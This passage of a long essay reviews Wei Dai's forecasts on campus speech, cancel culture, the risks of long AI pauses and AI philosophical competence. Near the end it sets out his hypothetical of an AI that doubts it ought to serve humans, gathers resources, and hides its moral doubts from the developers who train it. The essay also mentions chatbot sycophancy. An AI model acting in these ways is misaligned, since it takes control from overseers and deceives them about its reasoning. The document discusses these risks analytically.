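The commenter looks right up to this point, but then the government stepped in. In The Dispatch's *The worst of both worlds for campus free speech* (2025), FIRE's head reports a record 525 cases against scholars in 2025. Most come from a single episode at the US Naval Academy, but counting that episode as one case still leaves a record 216. Politicians had a part in 114 cases that year, compared with 102 in the previous 25 years combined. FIRE's *2025 sets new record for attempts to silence student speech* (2025) adds 273 attempts against students. Private citizens also joined in. Within two months of the killing of Charlie Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, FIRE recorded almost 100 scholars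 who had come under attack for their posts about it. These cases bear out the commenter's warning that any faction can pick up the tools for silencing people.

The Trump administration cut Columbia's funding by hundreds of millions of dollars and tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but a federal court blocked the Harvard ban. Agents detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish PhD student at Tufts, after she co-wrote an article urging the university to divest from Israel, and a judge later ordered her release. The administration called its action against Harvard a matter of national security. Its defenders can also say, with some justice, that universities had punished dissent for years and showed little sign of reforming themselves. FIRE's head accepts much of that criticism and thinks some federal reform is necessary, but calls these methods political payback. He adds that earlier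 administrations also pushed universities to restrict speech, though less directly, through civil-rights guidance. The pressure has continued. Luckhurst (2026), in *"Direct Repression" of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds*, reports that the campaign group Scholars at Risk found that government interference violated the autonomy of American universities in the past year.

The commenter therefore forecast the movement's course better than Wei Dai. Six years is too short to refute Wei Dai's prediction, which was about decades or centuries, and FIRE's head says the coalition on campus has not gone away. But Wei Dai made the prediction because he saw nothing likely to break the loop, and an election did much to break it. The commenter was also right that control of the government mattered, because a government can freeze research budgets and detain people, and students with a petition cannot.

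But Wei Dai asked about epistemic conditions, which have not clearly recovered. Palmer (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 37% of more than 1,000 college students considered free speech secure, down from 73% in 2016. The responses don't show whom the students feared, and students can see a growing threat to free speech even while campus rules improve. Still, neither forecaster seems to have considered that the movement might lose ground while open argument remained under as much pressure as before.

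Some of the movement's changes now pass the commenter's test. Clark and colleagues describe journal policies that let editors reject research for its potential harm to particular groups, and an editor who had never heard of social justice could apply them. The laws and rules of the backlash pass more easily. Boghossian and colleagues mention that Texas A&M told a philosopher to drop passages of Plato from a course because of new rules against advocating "race and gender ideology". Administrators can enforce such a rule without believing in it. However, the test does not measure how easily somebody else can repeal a change. A diversity office with a budget and staff would have passed in 2020, but many have since closed.

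One of Wei Dai's side predictions has held up well. He expected left-wing control of universities to make the right distrust academia even more and reject its best ideas along with the rest, among other harms. The Dispatch article cites Gallup polls in which 57% of Americans had high confidence in higher education in 2015 and 42% did in 2025, after a recent recovery. Those figures cover the whole public, not just the right, and the comparison starts five years before he wrote.

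## What unstable public opinion would mean for delaying or building AI

Wei Dai saw the movement that alarmed him as one example of a more general pattern. In 2019, before he asked whether epistemic conditions had always been this bad, he had been working on a theory of why societies go through such episodes. He concluded from it that a society that delayed building AGI might not keep its judgement long enough to benefit from the delay.

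### Competing to look clever or good

The theory starts from signalling, which is behaviour that shows other people a quality they can't observe directly. A student who finishes a hard degree signals intelligence, and a man who gives publicly to charity signals generosity, whether or not they think of it that way. Wei Dai had come to believe that civilisation rests largely on the side effects of people competing to signal such qualities. People do science partly to look clever and support good causes partly to look good, and institutions such as universities put their efforts to some use. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller counts intelligence among the virtues people signal. Wei Dai used "virtue signalling" only for displays of virtues other than intelligence, because he thought a society with far too much of either kind of signalling could go horribly wrong.

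One commenter objected that virtue signalling normally means a conscious bid for attention, as opposed to actual virtue. But the motive makes little difference to Wei Dai's theory, because a believer and a cynic who repeat the same slogan put the same pressure on the next person to repeat it.

Wei Dai and those who answered him suggested several things that might tip the balance towards virtue. Short posts on social media suit displays of loyalty better than careful thought. Search engines preserve old remarks, so someone can lose a job over a lapse years later, and companies that also fear being punished for lapses pass the pressure on to their employees. A society that feels threatened from outside needs competent people, which is why the United States changed its policies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Without an outside rival, people compete for rank inside the group by showing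 loyalty. One commenter gave the more mundane explanation that the early internet was hard to use and attracted people who admired cleverness, before everyone else joined.

The part of the theory about outside threats doesn't fit McCarthyism well. Americans in the early 1950s greatly feared the Soviet Union, yet they still competed to prove their loyalty. Wei Dai later wrote that what matters is the sense of external threat relative to internal threat. This version fits better, because McCarthy's targets were supposed traitors at home. But it allows an outside enemy to push a society either way, so the theory predicts much less.

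By October 2019 Wei Dai thought that virtue signalling spirals out of control once it passes some threshold. This could happen because repeating the approved opinion earns no credit when everyone does it, so anyone who wants to stand out has to say something stronger or denounce somebody who hasn't, until even silence looks suspicious. *EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization*, an EA Forum post from the summer of 2020, describes people who drew criticism for saying nothing during the George Floyd protests.

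The preference falsification that Kuran describes makes the threshold hard to predict. Suppose a hundred people privately dislike an orthodoxy. One will speak against it unprompted, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. All hundred end up speaking. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, the first person speaks, nobody follows, and support for the orthodoxy looks unanimous. The two groups hold almost identical private views, and no observer could have told beforehand which would revolt. The same arithmetic applies to the rise of a new orthodoxy, which is a good reason to take seriously Wei Dai's claim that nobody can predict which virtue a society will seize on next.

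Wei Dai did not think the cure was simply more intelligence signalling. He was about to write that too much of it could never do as much harm as the Cultural Revolution when he realised that AI risk might be a counterexample. Curiosity drives a lot of AI research, and it probably evolved partly as a way to show off intelligence. On this view, people who campaign for AI safety are trying to bring more virtue signalling into the field. He had known about both subjects for two decades without connecting them.

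### The argument against counting on a long delay

Wei Dai used to think that if humanity achieved strong global coordination on AI, or a stable world government, it could then spend centuries or even millennia working out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Such an AI would be far more capable than people and would reliably pursue the right goals. The Long Reflection is a similar proposal, in which humanity would put off irreversible steps for a long period while it works out its values. In October 2019 Dai wrote that recent cultural changes in the United States had made him more pessimistic about such plans.

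1. A long delay helps only if people's moral views improve while it lasts, or at least don't get much worse.
2. He had assumed that they would improve, because philosophers would gradually make progress and converge on the truth.
3. In fact, moral views often shift through unstable social dynamics that nobody understands well, and no country seems immune.
4. During a long delay, then, something like the Cultural Revolution may take hold of a society that already knows how to build AGI.
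5. Its members would be tempted to abandon the delay and build a superintelligence with their own values as soon as possible, even at greater risk of losing control of it.

The result would be value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values so firmly that later correction is impossible.

Step 4 depends heavily on the length of the delay. In 2020 one effective altruist guessed that the United States had a 1% to 10% chance of ending up with something close to a Cultural Revolution within a generation. If that guess is right, and each generation runs the same risk independently, the chance of at least one such episode in ten generations is between about 10% and 65%. This estimate covers only the United States, and a delay has to hold in every country that could end it.

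A commenter objected to step 3, arguing that as societies get richer, they move in fairly predictable directions, such as away from slavery and torture and towards gay rights. The commenter predicted that people will ban meat from animals once artificial meat is cheap and tasty, but was much less confident that they will ever care about the suffering of wild animals. Wei Dai answered that nobody had predicted that Russia and China would adopt communism while they were extremely poor. (He had listed three other examples but deleted them to keep "a safer distance from object-level politics".) The commenter replied that Russia in the early twentieth century was rich compared with countries in earlier centuries. That reply defends the theory but also weakens it, because almost any modern country is rich by that standard.

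They did agree, as a compromise, that another Cultural Revolution could happen but the longer trends would return afterwards. Wei Dai pointed out that this doesn't help, because if people build a superintelligence during the episode, the trends may never get the chance to return. He added that technologies invented during a long delay might stop such episodes from fading as they had in the past. The commenter then called the danger plausible and important, but doubted that anything like the Long Reflection would ever happen.

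Step 5 needs more support than Wei Dai gave it, because a movement might hate AI and smash the computers, or it might drive out the engineers it needed. Many movements could have no wish for a superintelligence, but a single one that wanted it would be enough. There is also some historical evidence that driving out engineers would not be decisive. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, about a year into the Cultural Revolution, while students were denouncing their teachers. And in Wei Dai's scenario the hard research is already done, so the movement only has to use it.

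Building AGI quickly would risk locking in whatever values its builders hold now, so none of this is a case for rushing. Wei Dai shared the commenter's doubt about the Long Reflection but thought it might be worth pushing for, because he was also pessimistic about the more direct routes to aligned AGI. He has since written that addressing some of the risks from AI will probably require a pause of several decades.

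### Diaries that nobody can burn

Wei Dai's father, who lived through the Cultural Revolution, used to tell him to look out for the next one, and Wei Dai had thought it crazy to worry about that in the West. He wrote that during the Cultural Revolution almost everyone who kept a diary, including his parents, either burned it or had it used as evidence against them. The party line changed constantly, so an entry that was orthodox when it was written could be a crime a year later.

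Many people today could not do the equivalent of burning a diary, because their messages sit on companies' servers and other people's phones. The campaign also ended because people became exhausted by the constant displays of loyalty, Mao died, and common sense returned, but such things might not end a future one. An AI system can search everyone's old messages for departures from the latest political line without tiring, and it could continue after the leader's death. This is the most concrete version of Wei Dai's suggestion that new technology might stop such episodes from fading.

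One commenter who shared the worry pointed out that Mao could not have carried out the Cultural Revolution alone, and suggested that poverty and a very narrow range of permitted opinion had helped. This commenter thought the United States might be at risk in 20 years but not yet. Another, following the political scientist Yascha Mounk, thought a Cultural Revolution requires largely unchecked power over institutions, and saw no realistic way for any American group to get it. AI weakens this objection a little. Mao depended on millions of willing young people to search houses and shame their elders, and a leader using AI would need far fewer. But someone would still have to control the police and have access to the data, so the danger seems greatest where a government already has both.

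### Harm to work on existential risk

In the 2020 thread, a commenter asked Wei Dai what specific harm he expected from left-wing control of universities. He expected scientists and future politicians to shift their attention from existential risks to current social justice issues. He also expected the right's growing distrust of academia to make it very difficult for society to coordinate on any large problem. He thought economics departments would produce worse ideas and the economy might stagnate.

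One reply was that organisations working on existential risk had grown well during the 2010s, when Wei Dai thought conditions had worsened. That is a good answer to his first point, and later events have strengthened it by showing that the field does not lack attention. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development.

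We can infer less about coordination from growth in the 2010s. *EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization* describes how coordination could fail: one party takes up the risks of AGI as its own issue and the other becomes sceptical in response, as happened with climate change. According to the post, non-partisan discussion of AI alignment would probably not last. By late 2026 the parties had not divided in quite that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei credits the Trump White House with backing outside evaluators inside AI companies and setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and has reasons to be polite to the government. Still, it's hard to imagine a Republican administration doing the equivalent for carbon emissions.

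### The warning to effective altruists

Wei Dai also worried about the people who were supposed to be working on these risks. In 2020 the effective altruism group in Munich invited the economist Robin Hanson to speak, then cancelled the talk. Wei Dai accepted that the organisers were doing their best in a difficult position, but he wrote that people in universities must have thought the same about their own first steps in this direction.

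He argued from a base rate. He thought academia, journalism, publishing, museums, technology companies and left-leaning local governments had all fallen to cancel culture, and he had read of it happening in a crochet group. Effective altruists, he concluded, should assume they were in serious danger unless they could explain why the same thing would not happen to them. They should not wait for a clear pattern, because by then it might be too late. A movement may not recover from losing the ability to discuss its problems, but if it only grows too slowly, it can keep trying new approaches.

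An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, replied that events had made him more worried than before, but that he still thought a full-scale takeover very unlikely. He said the movement had inherited strong norms from the rationalists, had often passed up popular positions that would have helped it grow, and depended less on American culture because it had branches in Britain and other countries. He added that readers had voted heavily in favour of Wei Dai's comments. Wei Dai thought the votes supported his own view, because many people agreed with him and yet it had taken an outsider with an independent income to say so. People had also told him privately that they were afraid to speak. The employee answered that others, including some with jobs in the movement, had spoken up before Wei Dai did, and that he too heard from frightened people, on both sides.

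The base rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wei Dai's list contains the institutions that made the news, and a crochet group that carried on as usual would not have been reported. But he was right that a friendly majority is poor protection. As in the example of the hundred people, an orthodoxy can win while most members privately oppose it, if they are afraid to speak.

Another commenter estimated about a 2–5% chance of suffering a serious loss for defending free speech. The commenter planned to keep defending it and to leave any group that objected. Wei Dai replied that being able to leave had not saved earlier causes from disaster when Hollywood drove out communists and universities drove out conservatives.

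The effective altruist who made the guess about a Cultural Revolution thought that the movement should stay out of such fights. He or she compared its position to that of an abolitionist in the late seventeenth century who hears that a distant acquaintance has been accused of witchcraft. Defending her would barely improve her chances and could ruin the campaign against slavery. On this view, effective altruists should treat a cultural revolution as something they can't control, and be careful about what they say and whom they associate with. An early version also advised them to disavow suspect associates quickly, but the author removed this after a reader pointed out that it meant taking part in the persecution.

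Critics replied that the movement's whole value lies in its members' ability to reason together honestly, and that the same logic would excuse an anti-poverty campaigner from opposing slavery. Each person who keeps quiet, even for good reasons, also makes it more dangerous for the next one to speak, so the advice is sound for one small group but helps to create the danger if everybody follows it. The author left room for individuals to follow their consciences, and those with little to lose, like Wei Dai, are the obvious candidates to speak out.

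### Delays of weeks, not centuries

The delays that AI companies were attempting by late 2026 were very different from the ones Wei Dai had in mind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

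Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. Waiting periods cause longer delays if companies keep them up as progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock (2026) made similar estimates for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

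| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some readers doubted the six-week delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and was calling the natural gap a pause. Another thought an employee would expose such a blatant deception.

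In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". Even if the chance of a new Cultural Revolution beginning in the United States is as high as 10% per generation, the chance of one beginning during a two-year delay is below 1%. Wei Dai's argument therefore gives almost no reason to oppose delays of this size.

The more pressing danger, which his opponent raised in 2019, is that another cultural revolution might coincide with the transition to an AI-based economy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that schedule, people would make decisions about AGI under something like the present political conditions, before the pressures on open argument had time to fade.

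Wei Dai's original problem matters again if the delay is longer. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. That agreement would have to survive several American elections and perhaps a change of leader in China. Anthropic's six weeks depend on what its managers believe this winter. A law or a treaty with inspectors could outlast a change in public opinion, but a movement that controlled the government could repeal the law or withdraw from the treaty.

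## The link to Wei Dai's doubts about human and AI philosophical competence

In the 2020 thread, Wei Dai expected left-wing control of universities to harm philosophy, among other things. He thought the left-wing movement was already taking over philosophy departments, and he expected this to damage philosophical inquiry and leave effective altruism with fewer and weaker leaders. He wrote that it would also affect AI alignment "in so far as it depends on correctly solving philosophical problems".

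The worry about departments looks weaker now. The committee of scholars that reported in 2026 found that the problem in philosophy was mostly confined to one subfield, and the people trying to align AI make little use of philosophers anyway. In 2025, Dai complained that alignment teams at AI companies had virtually no professional philosophers to consult, and he knew of only one working in the field, Amanda Askell. He compared this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He granted that the companies might have a reason to keep philosophers out, because bioethics has professional oversight and hasn't worked out that well. But he took this to mean that civilisation was not ready for advanced AI, and he didn't think it justified anyone in improvising.

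As long as philosophy departments contribute so little to alignment, ideologues can do little harm to it through them. But Wei Dai had argued well before 2020 that alignment depends on philosophy, and that claim would be just as troubling if every university had perfect academic freedom.

### Where the answers would come from

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai assumes that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, such as which beings are conscious. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which raises the same concern, describes two possible mistakes about consciousness: people might hand the universe over to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreat digital minds that do feel. Dai lists five ways humanity might get the answers if everything else about AI goes well.

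1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which is the study of what philosophical problems are and what makes a way of solving them reliable. They then program a sound method into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
4. Humanity stops technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and spends thousands or millions of years on the problems. This is a form of the Long Reflection.
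5. AIs accept correction from their users, and they protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have worked out the answers.

Other people had suggested the last two, which made him slightly more optimistic. He concluded that competition between developers, coordination failures and human users' weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. Philosophical difficulty therefore leaves AI developers even less room for error than they would otherwise appear to have.

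One commenter in a related discussion argued that democracy, free speech and economic growth already keep a society's options open without anyone having to settle ethics first. Wei Dai discussed whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions on the podcast of the research group Forethought in June 2026. Institutions can postpone many questions, but not all. For example, a society that runs millions of digital minds has to treat them in some way, even if it hasn't settled how they should be treated.

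### Why he would not leave philosophy to AI

Wei Dai doubts that a sufficiently capable AI could simply do the philosophy, because he thinks nobody understands how philosophy works well enough to build a machine that does it reliably. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how he came to this problem by repeatedly asking where the subject that interested him came from. He was interested in science at about ten, then in the philosophy of science, then in probability theory, and by 25 in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and at about 35 he began asking what that activity was.

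Newcomb's problem shows why philosophy is hard to define. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. People who take only the second box nearly always leave richer. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Supporters of each choice could agree on the results of a million trials and still disagree about which choice was rational.

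Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. Nobody knows how much of the tree one has to explore to solve a given problem, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. An AI can add branches much faster than people can read them, but it might judge poorly which ones are worth following. People would then be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions as well.

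He also has a more practical reason to expect AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get. Tests can check a program and software can check a proof, but philosophy and long-range strategy have no such test. AI could therefore speed up science, technology and the manipulation of people while the judgement needed to handle them well falls behind. One writer illustrated this kind of gap by imagining humanity with the technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460.

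Dai thinks AI might set philosophy back by becoming better at making bad ideas sound convincing than at finding good ones. He sees early signs of this in sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In 2020 he feared a world where people kept good objections to themselves, but if AI becomes this persuasive, people could voice their objections freely and still lose the argument to it. In a post about risks other than an AI takeover, Dai wrote that defending people against such persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades.

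Wei Dai himself noticed, however, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experimental results and philosophers mostly don't. He was not sure what followed from this. It makes the lag he predicts less certain, but faster reasoning is only useful if it is going in the right direction.

It may be hard even to tell how far behind AI is in philosophy, because we can often check a philosophical answer only against other philosophers' opinions.

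### Whether competence might come by default

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, create AIs that answer important moral questions correctly. Even if AIs get the answers wrong, he expects them to come closer than humans do. He thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but not as good as doctoral students.

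His main argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected for having children, not for getting Newcomb's problem right, but produced a general ability to reason that also works, to some extent, in philosophy. For example, philosophers have abandoned some views that serious people once held. A superintelligence might acquire philosophical competence in the same way, as a by-product of general intelligence. But he thinks it also might not, because reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs consistent, and an AI that starts from the wrong assumptions can have consistent beliefs that are false.

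The analogy shows that competence can arise without anyone aiming at it. But evolution produced only human-level competence, which Wei Dai considers too low. His opponents need a reason to think that an AI would far exceed that level in philosophy as well as in mathematics.

Bentham's Bulldog offers two plans for getting there. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works if judges can recognise philosophy better than their own, as many readers can recognise a great philosopher without being one. On another episode of the Forethought podcast, the host doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Errors could build up, because if each generation of graders slightly prefers persuasive arguments to sound ones, the last generation may be extremely persuasive but no wiser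 than the first.

The second plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written a lot about advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test these AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This is the better plan because it uses indisputable facts to eliminate some of the candidates. But two AIs might forecast equally well and disagree about whether a painless death harms a chicken, and their forecasting scores wouldn't show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions.

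One of Wei Dai's correspondents thought that Claude, Anthropic's model, already reasons better about philosophy than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. That may be enough if AI only has to do better than the people now in charge. Dai replied that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and wondered what answers Musk gets from his own model, Grok. An AI that reasons better than a leader is not much help if the leader chooses which AI to consult.

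### Whether there is a problem to solve

Some critics think Wei Dai is looking for something that doesn't exist. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objected that anyone who thinks about any problem long enough arrives at metaphilosophy, which suggests the concept is too broad to be useful. On this view, there may also be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The commenter thought people go astray when they reason abstractly without testing themselves against the world, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation.

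Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify. The commenter replied that it had clarified a great deal, including the commenter's own values, and that physicists need particle accelerators to make progress on their hardest questions. This is good advice for questions about what people want or how institutions fail, but it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where both sides already agree about everything observable.

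Wei Dai accepted that philosophy might have no right method and wished more people would study that possibility. Another commenter pointed out that even if no method is correct, people still have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand their decisions to agents smarter than themselves.

One commenter made a related criticism, that Wei Dai confuses being uncertain with being undecided. Someone who is uncertain about a question that has an answer needs more evidence or better arguments, but someone who is undecided between two incompatible ways of reasoning may only need to pick one, much like choosing which game to play. The commenter was optimistic about AI because the leading alignment researchers in effective altruism mostly share the commenter's approach to philosophy. If those researchers labelled the training data, the commenter expected to be satisfied with the AI's philosophy.

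But many other people would not be. Another of Wei Dai's readers imagined one AI that writes like Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher known for difficult prose about the instability of meaning, and another that appeals to evidence and logic. Philosophers trained in either tradition might say that the other AI is not doing philosophy. If there is nothing to discover in philosophy, then the people who label the data are choosing a philosophy for everyone who relies on the AI. That looks more like the value lock-in Wei Dai fears than a reason to stop worrying.

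The complaint about breadth is harder to answer. One critic worried that people could use a problem with no solution to justify very costly policies, such as a pause in AI development, without showing why they had to solve it. The critic thought philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it, partly through deals between people with different values. Someone else replied that metaphilosophy still deserved at least one full-time researcher, because the heuristics people use to dismiss it might be wrong.

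In 2023 Wei Dai could find almost nobody working on metaphilosophy. He described four people he knew. One expected the first aligned AGI to create digital copies of human minds, which would then do the philosophy. Another was confident in an unpublished solution but too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to other work. More recently, he has advised philosophers to begin by explaining the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, which seems more practical than trying to solve metaphilosophy outright.

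### A conflict between alignment and competence

Wei Dai had hoped for AIs that were both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. He now thinks the two goals may conflict. Nobody has settled what values are or whether any moral truths hold independently of what people want, so a competent philosopher today should be uncertain about both. If there are such truths, an AI might have a duty to follow them even where they conflict with what its users want. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely sure that it ought to serve humans. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until somebody solves moral philosophy, which is also roughly what he thinks a wise human should do.

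Developers who train an AI to be reliably aligned would then be penalising some of its better philosophical reasoning. He suggests that the AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with obedience. Or it might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect its behaviour. One reply was that developers could separate the two by building one system with no goals of its own to do philosophical research, another to give strategic advice on people's behalf, and others only to follow instructions. This could remove much of the conflict inside any single AI. But people would still have to decide what to do when the research system's conclusions contradicted theirs on something important, and they could retrain it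 until it stopped producing those conclusions.

### Why he wants a pause anyway

These doubts are a large part of Wei Dai's case for pausing AI development. Another user summed up his preferred plan as a pause combined with human intelligence enhancement, and Dai replied without disputing this. Some people would rather delay a pause until AI can help with the hard problems, which one of them thought might make the pause ten times as useful. Dai answered that by then AI would be most helpful in the wrong fields. He also saw no reason to assume there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and give people time to make the next generation of AIs better at philosophy, which would make a later pause more useful.

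This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019, when he doubted long delays because a society might lose its judgement before they ended. His 2020 forecast adds to the difficulty, because he expected bad epistemic conditions to last for decades if not centuries, and a pause of several decades would fall within the period when he trusted public reasoning least. He does not return to either point in his recent arguments for a pause.

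The positions are compatible if Wei Dai thinks a long pause is dangerous but the alternatives are worse. He already thought in 2019 that the Long Reflection might be worth pursuing for that reason. The risk also depends on how long the pause lasts. If the chance of something like a Cultural Revolution in the United States is 1–10% per generation, which is a rough guess, a thirty-year pause would carry about that much risk there, far less than a delay of centuries. Someone who thinks AI without a pause is much more dangerous than that could reasonably accept the risk.

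Enhancing human intelligence might not close the gap. Wei Dai believes that most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and enhancement could improve the capacity. But he also thinks that morality is largely a status game, in which people adopt values partly to gain standing, as in his theory of signalling. People tend to lose status by talking about this openly, so they ignore it, and he suspects that no technical or philosophical advance will change that. More intelligent people might just become better at gaining status. In the surveys of academics described earlier, PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars over controversial findings more often than their seniors did, and a lack of intelligence is an unlikely explanation.

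Others doubt that a long pause will happen. One person who replied to Wei Dai had believed since the early 1990s that no achievable pause would be long enough, and another doubted that a few decades would solve problems people had already worked on for centuries. When a user asked what he would do without a pause, Wei Dai said that good strategic advice from AI might then matter more than good philosophy, because he had come to think that humans are terrible at strategy too. People could begin by asking the AI what they should ask it. They would still need a way to know whether to trust the answer, and he expected that persuading leaders and the public to listen would be a separate problem.
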